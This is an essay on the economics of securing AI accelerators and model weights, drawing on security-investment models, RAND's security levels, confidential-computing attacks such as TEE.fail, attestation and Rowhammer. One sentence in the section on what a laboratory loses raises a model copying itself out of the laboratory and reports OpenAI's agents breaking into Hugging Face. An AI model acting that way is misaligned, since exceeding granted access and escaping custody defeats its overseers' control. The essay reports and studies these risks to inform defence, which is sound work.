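Other protections can reuse the components of confidential computing. A government that wants to check where an accelerator is or what firmware it runs needs much the same keys, security processor and verification service, and paying customers have already covered the cost of developing them. For example, Nvidia's optional location software relies on the GPU's confidential computing functions, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

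In the worked example, reusing existing parts can change the vendor's decision. Suppose it cuts the cost of designing the protection from $200 million to $50 million and the cost of adding it from $100 to $20 per chip, while buyers of 100,000 chips still pay $1,000 per chip for it. The vendor then earns $98 million before design costs and $48 million after them, instead of losing $110 million, so it builds the protection.

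But the vendor still sells the protection only as an option, so 98% of the chips lack it. Society gains $63 million from the option and would gain $700 million if every chip had the protection. The vendor would have to raise its price by about $40 without losing sales to make as much money from protecting every chip as it does from the option. Shared parts can therefore lead a vendor to build a protection without bringing it into general use. They would also make a government requirement cheaper to meet, because fitting the protection to every chip would cost $150 million in total instead of $700 million.

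Protections that have less in common with a paid product benefit less from its development. A trustworthy meter of computing use could reuse confidential computing's signing key, but engineers would still have to design the meter.

### Whose attacks the vendor plans for

A borrowed part also comes with the limits that the vendor set for its original purpose. Confidential computing is meant to protect customers from a cloud operator who is curious, dishonest or hacked. Gu and colleagues describe a strong attacker that the system should withstand, one who controls the server's firmware and operating system, has physical access to the machine, and can tap the connection to the GPU or remove the GPU. The design does not cover an attacker who opens the chip's package to probe the wiring or memory inside, or an operator who refuses to run the job.

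That is a sensible limit for a tenant of a large cloud, because opening a package is difficult and can easily ruin the chip, and an employee would struggle to do it unnoticed. A smuggler, by contrast, owns the chips, can work on them in private for months and may be willing to ruin a few. Location checks that rely on the same keys have to withstand smugglers, whom the system was not designed to stop.

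Weaknesses elsewhere in the system can also expose the data a GPU is meant to protect. Researchers have published physical attacks on the CPUs that host confidential virtual machines, and chip makers have treated some of these attacks as outside what their products promise to stop. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine holds the data before sending it to the GPU.

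Apple responded by adding its own protections, so that it does not rely solely on confidential computing against attackers with privileged access. It keeps a permanent, verifiable record of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service to guard against tampering in the supply chain. For the most sensitive components, it also requires attestation that relies on at least two independent vendors, so that one vendor's failure alone would not expose users' data. Few customers could get a cloud company to agree to this, and the additions protect only the machines that serve Apple.

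Some of the protections tenants want also make it harder for outsiders to monitor what they run. Asad and Grunseid found that the GPU's detailed timing and profiling tools stop working in confidential mode. Nvidia disabled them because their readings could reveal something about the protected data. An inspector who wanted to know how much computation a training run had used would need similar readings, so Nvidia would have to provide a separate, signed channel for them. A cloud company trying to spot dangerous training runs among its tenants would also see less than it would without confidential mode.

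Protection against physical attack could improve if customers begin to worry about it more. When SpaceXAI installs a model in another company's building, the people who might copy the weights have physical access to the machine. If many developers sell models this way, they will have a commercial reason to ask for chips that resist physical attack. Those chips would also be harder for smugglers to tamper with.

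## When the harm falls on people outside the sale

Customers buy confidential computing to prevent their own losses. But a stolen AI model can also harm people who have no contract with the laboratory, the cloud company or the chip vendor, and none of those firms earns anything by protecting them. Some simple economic models show how much protection the market fails to provide as a result.

### What a firm should spend to protect itself

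The best-known model of security spending comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no new protection. Let L be the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks at all. The firm's expected loss is then vL. Spending z lowers the probability of a breach, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. A simple curve with this property is

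S(z) = v / (αz + 1)

where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. The firm gains [v − S(z)] × L from the lower risk and pays z, so it should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar. This happens at

z* = (√(vαL) − 1) / α

If vαL is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing.

On this curve, the best amount to spend is never more than 25% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb also studied two wider families of curves and found that the limit for both was 1/e, or about 37%. A firm that expects to lose $50 million should therefore spend at most about $18 million on preventing the loss, and usually much less.

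The 37% limit is a poor guide to chip design because it assumes no fixed costs and that even a small sum buys some protection. If a new security module would cost $45 million to develop and would remove the whole $50 million expected loss, the firm should build it, even though the cost is 90% of the loss. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, since a firm facing ruin would not simply compare average costs with average savings. Their model suits spending that a firm can increase gradually better, such as spending on monitoring and security staff.

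### Counting the harm to others

Suppose a laboratory knows that someone will try to steal its model. Without further protection, the attempt has a 50% chance of success (v = 0.5), and α is one per million dollars. A theft would cost the laboratory $100 million and everyone else $900 million. These figures are invented, like those for the chip vendor.

| | Laboratory counts only its own loss | Laboratory counts everyone's loss |
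|---|---|---|
| Best spending | $6.1m | $21.4m |
| Chance of theft | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| Laboratory's expected loss | $7.1m | $2.2m |
| Outsiders' expected loss | $63.6m | $20.1m |
| Spending plus all expected losses | $76.8m | $43.7m |

The laboratory in the left column has been careful enough to cut the risk from 50% to 7%. Spending another $15.3 million would save it only $4.8 million but would save outsiders $43.5 million.

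The size of the problem depends on the firm's share of the total harm. With this curve, a firm that bears a share s and spends anything leaves the chance of a breach 1/√s times as high as it should be. The chance is 41% too high if the firm bears half the harm, and ten times as high as it should be if the firm bears a hundredth. A laboratory that would itself lose less than $2 million would spend nothing in this example, however much outsiders stood to lose.

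### When security depends on several firms

Most AI systems depend on more than one firm's precautions. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyses how much effort each person sharing a system puts into keeping it working. Each person bears the burden of their own effort, but all of them benefit if the system works. The outcome depends on whether the sum of their efforts, the smallest effort or the largest determines reliability.

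| Security depends on | Who sets the level | AI infrastructure that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Whoever gains most relative to their costs; the others do nothing | Finding flaws in shared software, such as Linux or the drivers for a popular chip |
| The weakest link | Whoever gains least relative to their costs | Copies of the same weights in several data centres |
| The best shot | Whoever gains most relative to their costs; the others do nothing | Developing an open design for a tamper-evident enclosure that any vendor can copy |

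Varian was thinking of programmers and system administrators, so the AI examples are a matter of judgement. Real systems also mix the cases.

When a system's reliability depends on the participants' total effort, one party does all the work and considers only its own benefit. It therefore does no more as more people come to rely on the system, although more would be worth doing. When reliability depends on the weakest link, nobody gains by doing more than the least willing participant. If participants' costs differ, adding more of them makes the system less reliable, because a newcomer may find security especially expensive. A laboratory takes this risk when it adds a fifth cloud company to the four it already rents from.

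These differences affect what a government should pay for. IFP's proposed $30 million research programme suits a best-shot problem, since one successful design would be enough for everybody. Paying for better security at one data centre would do little about a weakest-link problem. Varian shows that the legal remedies differ too, since a fine on whoever can prevent failure most cheaply works for total effort, while a weakest-link problem needs a standard of care that applies to everyone.

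Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, examine firms that can suffer from a neighbour's carelessness as well as their own. For example, a bag that one airline failed to check can end up on another airline's plane. Suppose a firm has a chance p of suffering a loss L through its own weakness, and a chance q of suffering the same loss through an unprotected neighbour. If the neighbour has invested in protection, the firm should invest when protection costs less than pL. If the neighbour hasn't, the firm should invest only when protection costs less than p(1 − q)L, because its own protection is useless whenever the loss comes through the neighbour.

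Suppose two cloud companies hold copies of the same model. Each would lose $100 million in business if a thief took either copy, and each unprotected copy has a 30% chance of theft. Protecting a copy completely costs $25 million. If the other company has protection, a company cuts its expected loss by $30 million by buying its own, so it buys it. If the other company has none, buying protection cuts the expected loss by only $21 million, so it doesn't. The companies can therefore settle into both buying protection, at $25 million each, or neither buying it, with each expecting to lose $51 million.

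The company gains less from protecting its own copy when more of its neighbours are unprotected. With three unprotected neighbours, it would gain only about $10 million. Kunreuther and Heal find that in some situations the incentive to protect approaches zero as the number of unprotected neighbours grows.

A laboratory that rents from both companies could solve this problem by writing the protection into both contracts. Nobody can do that when competing laboratories hold similar models and a thief can choose the least guarded one. Brookings' *Interdependent Security*, a policy brief on the same kind of problem, concludes that such security generally cannot be left to the private market alone. Even a perfect agreement among the firms would cover only their own losses, not outsiders'.

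### What a laboratory loses when a thief copies its model

RAND calls model weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work. Producing them requires spending on data, algorithms and computing, and a rival company that stole them could sell the same service without those costs.

Outsiders face different dangers, including cyberattacks that use the stolen model and a shift in power between states. A model might also copy itself out of the laboratory, which seems less far-fetched after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

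Some people expect laboratories' own interests to provide most of the protection needed. Laboratories certainly have a lot to lose if a model is stolen, and the amount may be rising. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) argue in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that as AI takes over AI research, a leading model becomes worth more for the research it does inside the laboratory than for what customers pay to use it. If a theft would cost the laboratory $10 billion and outsiders another $10 billion, the formula above puts the chance of theft only 41% above the best level. That excess is much smaller than in the invented case, where outsiders bore nine-tenths of the harm.

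But a laboratory's loss depends heavily on who the thief is. An intelligence agency that quietly uses a stolen model to break into foreign networks takes no customers from the laboratory. The laboratory still has its own copy and may never discover the theft. It could therefore lose little in the cases that are most dangerous for everyone else. The rival view is more convincing for theft by competitors and ransom-seeking criminals than for theft by states.

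The public's stake in securing any one model also changes over time. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a Substack post, most of the known leading Chinese models have open weights, which anyone can download. Once an open model is as capable as a closed one, stealing the closed one adds little danger. Strong security is therefore most valuable to the public while a laboratory's model is well ahead of the open ones.

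Laboratories also have to protect their methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief who learned those methods could save years of work. But no chip feature would prevent employees who know the methods from giving them away in conversation or at a conference.

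Gordon and Loeb found that a firm may rationally decide not to protect information that is very hard to secure. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending on security was worthwhile only if the chance of a successful attack was between about 10% and 70%. A laboratory might reason the same way about methods that hundreds of employees know, even if outsiders would prefer it to protect them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see some hope of protecting such methods, and recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it.

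### The five security levels

RAND set out its security levels for model weights in 2024. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker the defences should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level organisations, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

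RAND's team identified 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the team's report by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote that report. A laboratory has to defend against every kind its likely attackers could use, so even a single company faces a weakest-link problem.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft SL5 standard for a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from leading laboratories. They describe the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, with skills years ahead of anything public and a budget of up to $1 billion.

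To keep out such an attacker, a laboratory would have to develop and train its most sensitive models on a network disconnected from all outside networks. Each copy of the weights would stay in an enclave within a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks or other physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They speculate that the laboratory could instead carry updates between sites once a day.

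The building would follow many of the rules for US government rooms that hold classified information, with shielding against stray radio signals and double-door entrances that let people through one at a time. Staff would need extensive vetting, and two people would have to approve any important operation involving the weights.

For a company in a race with others, the slower research could cost more than the buildings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect similar measures to force hard trade-offs between security and productivity, and think some might be impossible without government help. Varian's analysis of attackers gives another reason to involve governments. If success is worth more to the attacker than to the defender, relative to each side's costs, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacks still continue. A state may want a stolen model for military use, while a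 laboratory mainly considers its own business when deciding how much to spend on protecting the model.

The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, rather than adopt all of it now. That makes sense for buildings and chips, which take years to prepare. But each laboratory would still decide when to switch it on, and would have the same reason as before to give outsiders' losses too little weight.

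### Where the laboratories stand

Leading laboratories don't publish their own ratings on RAND's scale. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most were just completing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few of the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4. This is one expert's impression, though she works closely with the laboratories' security staff.

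SL5 is still some way off, and the March 2026 draft treats it as a goal for later in the decade. The draft's contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, although they don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

By Gordon and Loeb's reasoning, laboratories would leave a gap between SL3 and SL5 if they protected themselves against rivals and criminals but gave little weight to the harm that a hostile state could do to others. Such a gap doesn't prove underinvestment, because some of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet.

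Suitable AI accelerators are part of what is missing. Thiergart and colleagues want one that can protect its memory and check its code even if an intruder controls the server around it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for both. Current chips also can't stop an intruder from combining several permitted operations to leak data. A laboratory could avoid this last problem by running only programs it has checked in advance, alone and in combination, but that would complicate its work.

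Thiergart and colleagues advise laboratories to approach vendors while the vendors are still planning a chip's architecture, because safety-critical features take years to develop. A laboratory that gives little weight to outsiders' losses has less reason to ask for these features, so vendors see less demand and may leave them out, even if they would have built them for a paying customer.

### Can a supplier charge for safety?

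Laboratories and cloud companies do ask for protection against their own losses, and a supplier can charge them for it. Nikita Tsoy works out how well this can function in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which models one AI provider and several competing firms that pay for access. A travel agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice, for example, and the agency would suffer the damage to its reputation. Events happen in this order:

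1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety training.
2. It bargains over a fee with each firm separately.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to do for its own product.
4. The firms compete for customers.

A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the amount of training data the firm adds and n is the amount from the provider. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, which makes the provider's data less effective because they are less specific to the firm's product. The term b reflects how much the firm loses from accidents that training could prevent, and β how quickly training reduces them. As Tsoy points out, this has the same mathematical form as one of Gordon and Loeb's curves.

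Competition makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, but the industry gains nothing when customers move between firms. With five firms, moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for about 53% more safety training than would be best for the industry.

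Adding competitors doesn't always make products safer. Each firm then sells less, so it gains less from reducing its accidents, and total investment in safety can fall.

The provider has the opposite problem, because its safety training benefits all the firms but it receives only part of that benefit in fees. The firms would be willing to pay for more training if they negotiated together, but each bargains alone. If the firms pay by subscription and also train the model themselves, bargaining power is equal, and ρ = 0.5, the provider collects only about a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry.

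In that case the final products are no less safe, because the firms make up for what the provider leaves out. But money is wasted, because five firms each pay for something the provider could have done once. The provider's choice affects safety directly only if the firms do no training of their own.

Tsoy also finds that requiring a minimum level of safety raises investment, but too strict a rule could drive the provider out of the market. If a law merely shifted some existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider would raise its fees and investment would stay the same. Adding more providers would also change the fees but not the investment.

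### Does the argument extend to chipmakers?

Part of Tsoy's analysis applies to AI chips. A chip vendor supplies cloud companies and laboratories that would lose money in a breach, and it can charge them for lowering that risk. Sales of confidential computing fit this pattern. Chipmakers may even be better placed than Tsoy's provider in some respects. Tsoy finds that a provider with more bargaining power invests more, and a dominant vendor such as Nvidia has a lot. The five companies that own most AI computing capacity could also agree on a request more easily than hundreds of small customers could.

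But a chip vendor's customers can't make up for its omissions as easily. A business can give a chatbot more safety training, but a cloud company can't add tamper protection inside a finished chip. It can hire guards and install cameras, which help against some thieves but don't prevent smuggling by the chip's owner. If the vendor does too little, the finished system is likely to be less secure, not just more expensive. A chip feature also has a large upfront design cost, whereas Tsoy assumes firms can increase their investment gradually.

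Tsoy also considers only everyday errors that become rarer with more training, not catastrophic risks. A company that rents out accelerators would bear little of the harm if a hostile state used a stolen model in a major cyberattack, so it would have little reason to pay a vendor extra to prevent one.

In the chip vendor example, protecting all 5 million chips would be worth $100 million to buyers and $750 million to outsiders. Even with perfect bargaining between the vendor and its customers, the vendor could collect at most $100 million toward the $700 million cost. The calculation would change only if buyers had to bear the $150 of outside harm per chip, for instance through liability. Every buyer would then gain at least $150 per chip from a protection that cost $140, and the vendor could fit it to every chip at a profit.

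## When buyers cannot tell good protection from bad

Even if buyers bore all the harm from a theft of model weights, they might hesitate to pay for protection, because they often cannot tell whether it would stop a thief.

### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the example of used cars. A seller knows whether a car is sound or a "lemon", but buyers don't, so they offer a price that reflects the average car. Some owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw. Average quality then falls, buyers lower their offers, and more owners of good cars withdraw. Eventually there may be no good cars for sale, even though some buyers would pay a fair price for one.

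Suppose that real protection costs a chip vendor $100 per chip and is worth $150 to the buyer. (In the main example outsiders gained the $150. Here the buyer gains it, which leaves externalities out of the calculation.) A worthless imitation costs almost nothing, and buyers can't tell the two apart. If buyers think that a share p of vendors' claims are true, they will pay at most $150 × p. An honest vendor needs at least $100, so it can survive only if

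150p ≥ 100, or p ≥ 2/3.

If buyers believe 60% of the claims, they will pay $90. The honest vendor loses $10 on each chip and stops selling real protection, while imitators earn $90. Even when buyers believe 80% of the claims and pay $120, the honest vendor earns only $20 and an imitator earns the full $120, so every vendor has a reason to cheat. If real protection costs $140 per chip, as it does in the main example once design is included, buyers have to believe 93% of the claims for the honest vendor to break even.

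The imitators need not be frauds, because a market can also fill up with weak protection that its makers sincerely believe in.

### What buyers learn, and when

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when the buyer discovers them.

| Kind of quality | When the buyer learns it | Examples in an accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Before buying | Speed, memory size, price |
| Experience | In use | Breakdowns, electricity use, how well the software works |
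| Credence | Perhaps never | Resistance to a skilled attacker |

*Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) classifies security products as credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. A protection that nobody has attacked looks the same as one that works, and so does one that a spy has defeated without leaving a trace. Even after a known break-in, investigators often can't agree on a single cause, because the intruder passed through several companies' products.

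The buyer of a chip at least owns the evidence of its weaknesses, which anyone with enough skill, time and money could find in the silicon. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) distinguishes information that a buyer doesn't have from information that is merely hard to extract, and uses diesel cars as its example. Some Fiat engines reportedly switched off their emission controls after 22 minutes of driving. Any owner could in principle have discovered this, but hardly any had the equipment or a reason to look.

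Speed is easier to measure and advertise than security. According to *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020), if all vendors added a defence that slowed their chips slightly, none would lose customers to the others and everyone would be safer. But a vendor that added it alone would fall behind on speed benchmarks and gain nothing that buyers could measure. As Hastings points out, each vendor then has reason to leave the defence out, even if all of them would prefer that everyone include it.

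Benchmark scores may affect sales more than the slowdown itself, which users may not notice. *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?* (Hastings, Chilton and Sethumadhavan, 2022), the lump-sum experiment with slowed home computers, also tested whether people noticed the difference. Only about 20% of 49 participants could say which of two nearly identical office tasks had run slower. The tasks were light and nobody had told the participants to watch for a change, so data-centre operators would certainly notice more.

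Sellers may sacrifice a quality that buyers can't easily see to improve one that they can, as Intel did when it moved SGX from home computers to servers. The early version protected a few hundred megabytes of memory at most, with a strong method that encrypted the same data differently each time. Servers needed up to a terabyte, and the strong method would have slowed them badly, so Intel switched to a weaker one that always encrypts the same data at the same memory location in the same way. Customers could easily see that the protected memory had grown, but only specialists would have noticed the weaker encryption.

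### How well buyers judge security

Joseph Hubback, a consultant, interviewed more than 100 people for Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020). About half were chief information security officers, many of them at very large companies or in government. The interviewees shared no common definition of what makes security technology effective. Only about a fifth of the security chiefs brought up penetration testing, in which a hired team tries to break in, and only a couple spent more than $10,000 per test.

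More than half of respondents said they relied on the opinions of peers. One chief technology officer guessed that 80% of organisations don't really investigate whether a product works, 19% look into it and 1% test it fully. If that is roughly right, much of the advice that peers pass on is not based on any testing. A security vendor, Garrison Technology, paid for Hubback's time. The figures for testing count only what people mentioned without prompting, so they may be too low.

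Surveys also suggest that many buyers struggle to judge security products and vendors. Axios' *Users in dark about security products' effectiveness* (2019) reported that 53% of 577 IT managers did not know whether their security products worked. In Sophos' *The cybersecurity trust reality in 2026*, 43% of respondents said they lacked the skills or knowledge to assess vendors. Small businesses said this only 8% more often than large ones. Security vendors were involved in both surveys, which measured respondents' confidence rather than the accuracy of their judgments.

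In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that a person with physical access to a server could defeat Intel's and AMD's versions of confidential computing with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of this type of attack at around $170,000. The researchers also ran work on an unprotected GPU while passing Nvidia's attestation.

In a short security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that such physical attacks are "out of scope", and AMD takes a similar position. The security writer Bruce Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what this technology is supposed to guard against.

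Many sophisticated customers apparently believed that secure enclaves protect against physical attacks. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, compared the chipmakers' exclusion of such attacks with public statements by companies that use the technology. Anthropic had written that the technology included protections against physical attacks. Meta and Nvidia, which sells the technology, had both described it as a defence against anyone with physical access to the hardware. Goodin counted more than a dozen other organisations with confusing, misleading or false descriptions.

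Marketing staff may have written some of these statements, so they don't prove that the companies' engineers were mistaken. Meta also told Goodin that WhatsApp had extra protections that would stop an attacker from impersonating its servers. But smaller customers read such descriptions when deciding whom to trust. If Nvidia and Meta can misstate the product's limits in public, a hospital that rents a few GPUs is unlikely to understand them.

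### Buyers who can test for themselves

The very large companies that buy most AI accelerators can afford to test protection much more easily than the hospital can. A telecoms security chief told Hubback that each detailed set of tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In the lemons example, a buyer gains at most $50 per chip from finding real protection ($150 − $100), so a $300,000 test pays for itself only on an order of more than 6,000 chips. On an order of 500,000, it would add 60 cents per chip.

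Some large buyers review the protections themselves. Google has published reviews of AMD's and Intel's confidential computing. In February 2025 it reported a weakness in how AMD processors check updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. Amazon and Google also build their own security hardware, called Nitro and Titanium. When all customers receive the same chips, a flaw that Google persuades a vendor to fix is fixed for all of them.

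But skill doesn't always make up for missing information. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University studied Nvidia's largely unpublished design and scanned about 4 million addresses through which a server can read the GPU's control registers. With confidential mode on, 1,042 of them still returned data, and Nvidia has not published a list that would show whether any of those is dangerous. The team also examined six routes that data take between the processor and the GPU, and found that one left information about commands unencrypted, which could let a dishonest operator track what the GPU was being told to do. The team could not assess the route used by CUDA because that software is closed.

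A very large customer, such as a cloud company, may be able to demand the missing documents under a confidentiality agreement, but the tenants who rent its servers still have to take its word for the result. A cloud company that hasn't tested a chip thoroughly can publish the same assurances as one that has. The lemons problem therefore moves from the sale of the chip to the rental of the server.

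The attacker also has an advantage in scale. Debate Security gives a hypothetical example in which a criminal group spends $500,000 looking for a flaw in one product that it can use against many victims, while each victim spends $10,000 on testing the same product. Fifty victims could match the group's budget by pooling their money, but if they tested separately, they would mostly repeat the same work.

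### Reputation

A vendor that cheats risks its reputation. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler showed in 1981 how this risk can keep a seller honest without legal enforcement. The seller charges more than its costs, and customers stop buying if they catch it cheating. It stays honest as long as the future profits it would lose are worth more than the money it could save by cutting quality.

The threat depends on how quickly customers find out. Suppose the vendor sells the same number of chips every year, charges a premium of m over the $100 cost of real protection, and discounts future profits at 10% a year. If it secretly leaves the protection out, it saves $100 per chip until buyers discover the truth after T years, and then it loses the business for good. Honesty pays only if

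m > 100 × (1.1^T − 1).

If buyers discover cheating after one year, a premium of $10 is enough to deter it. If they take four years, the premium has to be $46, and if they take five, $61. But no buyer will pay a premium above $50, because the protection is worth only $150. Reputation therefore fails in this example if cheating stays hidden for much more than four years, which is a short time for a weakness in silicon to go unnoticed.

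Carl Shapiro argued in 1983 that a new seller has to supply good quality at a low price until customers learn to trust it, and recovers that early loss by charging a premium later. The loss is larger when customers learn slowly. A start-up with a better security design may then be unable to break into a market where customers already trust an established vendor, whether or not that trust is deserved.

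The history of confidential computing suggests that vendors face only a mild penalty for weak security. Unmitigated Risk's timeline lists new attacks on Intel's and AMD's versions in 2023, 2024 and 2025, when the big cloud companies began to promote the technology for AI. "These features keep getting broken," the security researcher HD Moore told Goodin, but vendors go on selling them. Customers may reasonably have decided that imperfect protection was better than none. They also had few alternatives, since a 2025 attack affected all the main suppliers.

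### Warranties

A warranty can work where reputation doesn't, because vendors whose products fail more often pay out more. Suppose real protection cuts the chance of a breach from 10% to 1%, and a breach costs the buyer $1,667 per chip, so the protection is worth $150 per chip, as before. A vendor that sells an imitation saves $100 per chip but pays out on an extra 9% of its chips. A warranty that pays more than $1,111 per breached chip, two thirds of the buyer's loss, therefore removes the gain from cheating. If the buyer can prove the cause of only half the breaches, the payout has to exceed $2,222, which is more than the buyer's loss.

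Actual warranties are much weaker. Woods and Moore's *Cyber warranties* examined 15 that came with security products such as firewalls and routers. Ten promised only to repair or replace a defective product and excluded the costs of an attack. Of the other five, four covered some of the customer's own costs, such as hiring investigators, and one covered only ransom payments. None covered harm to third parties.

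Some exclusions were odd. One network-monitoring company would pay only for breaches by advanced, persistent attackers, who are presumably the hardest to stop. Woods and Moore still see some value in the exclusions, because a vendor has to admit what its product can't do when it writes them.

More encouragingly, Woods later found that among 31 products that protect individual computers, the five sold with warranties had an average customer rating of 4.81 out of 5, compared with 4.46 for the rest. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the comparison draws on 13,600 ratings, but customers who can't judge security may have been rating customer support instead. Woods, who also worked for a cyber insurer, found no security warranty on any software outside the security industry.

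A promise to pay for failures is harder to back for chips than for used cars, because used cars break down one at a time, while a single design flaw affects every chip of the same model. In the example, paying $1,111 on all 5 million chips would cost about $5.6 billion. Nvidia could afford that, but a small competitor with equally good protection could not credibly promise it.

### Bounties and open designs

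Many vendors run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Offering a high reward costs little if a product has few flaws, so it can signal quality as a warranty does. Apple, for example, has offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws in Private Cloud Compute.

An unclaimed reward is little evidence that a product is secure unless capable people have tried to win it, and hardware research takes expensive equipment and months of work. An intelligence agency may also pay more for a flaw than the vendor would, on condition that the finder tells nobody else. Even if the flaw is reported, the vendor may be unable to fix it. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated that no update can repair the memory encryption in its current processors. A vendor in that position will have paid for a report that brings it bad publicity, and its customers have to wait for the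 next chip to get a fix.

Publishing the design deals with the secrecy that hampered the IBM team. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust. A root of trust is the small part of a chip that checks its firmware at start-up and provides the basis for its attestation. Anyone can read Caliptra's design and look for mistakes. Two of the four companies are among the largest buyers of accelerators, which suggests that big customers want designs they can inspect.

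But an open design shows only what the manufacturer was supposed to build. A buyer still has to trust that the finished silicon matches it, or pay a laboratory to take samples apart. Caliptra also covers only a small fraction of an accelerator, and an attacker can exploit a weakness in the rest. Someone also has to review the design, and each company that uses it would rather another company paid for the review.

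### What attestation adds

Remote attestation shows that a chip's protection is present and switched on, but not how strong it is. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting facts about AI models, such as how they were trained or tested, has to assume that Intel's and Nvidia's hardware works as described, and it excludes physical attacks. Two chips can also carry the same label but offer different protection. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that confidential mode on Nvidia's H100 leaves the GPU's own memory and the direct links between GPUs unencrypted, while the newer B100 encrypts both.

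Even so, attestation can rescue a failing market. Suppose that 60% of vendors' and cloud companies' claims describe real protection, 25% describe protection that is missing or switched off, and 15% describe protection that is present but worthless. Buyers will pay only $90 for protection that costs $100 to supply, so honest sellers leave. Attestation exposes the 25%, which raises the share of good protection among the remaining claims to 80% (60 out of 75). Buyers will then pay $120, which covers the cost. If instead 15% of claims described missing protection and 25% described worthless protection, the share would rise only to about 71%. Sellers who can no longer get away with omitting protection may also start supplying weak protection instead.

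All this depends on keeping the signing keys secret. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, and could then sign false reports. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told Goodin that a user can't tell whether a server is in a reputable data centre or in an attacker's basement. The researchers suggest that customers accept reports only from processors known to be in secure buildings. Some blockchain services have started doing this, but their users then have to trust whoever runs the building, and confidential computing was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

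## Protections that need several companies to act

An accelerator's memory comes from one company, the circuit that controls the memory from another, and the finished server often from a third. Any of them might be able to fix a flaw such as Rowhammer, which lets a program flip bits it isn't allowed to change, so each can wait for the others to do it. A protection such as CHERI, a processor design that blocks many memory errors, works only if chipmakers and software companies both invest in it, and neither wants to invest first.

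### Who pays to fix Rowhammer

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away unless the chip keeps refreshing it. As manufacturers packed the cells closer together, heavy use of one row of cells began to disturb the charge in neighbouring rows. Researchers showed in 2014 that a program could flip bits reliably this way, and a working attack followed in 2015.

At first, the owner of an affected computer could do little except refresh the memory more often. In the worst case, the memory would need refreshing seven times as often, which would slow the computer and use much more energy. Adam Hastings and Simha Sethumadhavan argue in *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* that this put the whole burden on users, although the flaw was in a product they had bought.

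A better defence could go into the memory chip or into the memory controller, which usually sits on the processor and tells the memory when to refresh. Different companies make the two parts, and each could say the other was responsible for the problem.

Suppose that an unfixed flaw would cost each company $100 million in lost sales, and that any one of them could fix it for everybody at a cost of $50 million. Each would rather pay than live with the flaw, but would prefer another company to pay. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. If n identical companies decide independently, a fix costs c, and an unfixed flaw costs each of them b, the chance that nobody acts is

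(c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

The chance that no company fixes the flaw is 25% with two companies and 35% with three, so adding another company that could fix it makes a fix less likely. But real companies can talk to each other, and one with far more to lose than the rest would probably act alone.

Makers of memory and of controllers could talk to each other through JEDEC, a trade body that sets the standards for how their products work together. JEDEC can't force a company to comply, but a memory maker that ignored the standards would lose most of its customers. Its members also include large buyers of memory, such as cloud, car and defence companies. Hastings and Sethumadhavan think these buyers probably pushed JEDEC to take Rowhammer seriously, though they infer this from who the members are.

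JEDEC's first attempt, in 2014, was an optional feature that refreshed the rows next to a heavily used one. Each memory maker designed its own version and kept the details secret. Researchers later found that two of three makers' chips were still vulnerable, while the third resisted many variants of the attack. In 2020 JEDEC introduced a tighter standard for low-power memory, in which both sides of the industry share the work. The hardware counts how often a program uses each region and triggers extra refreshes when the count gets too high, which ordinary programs should rarely cause.

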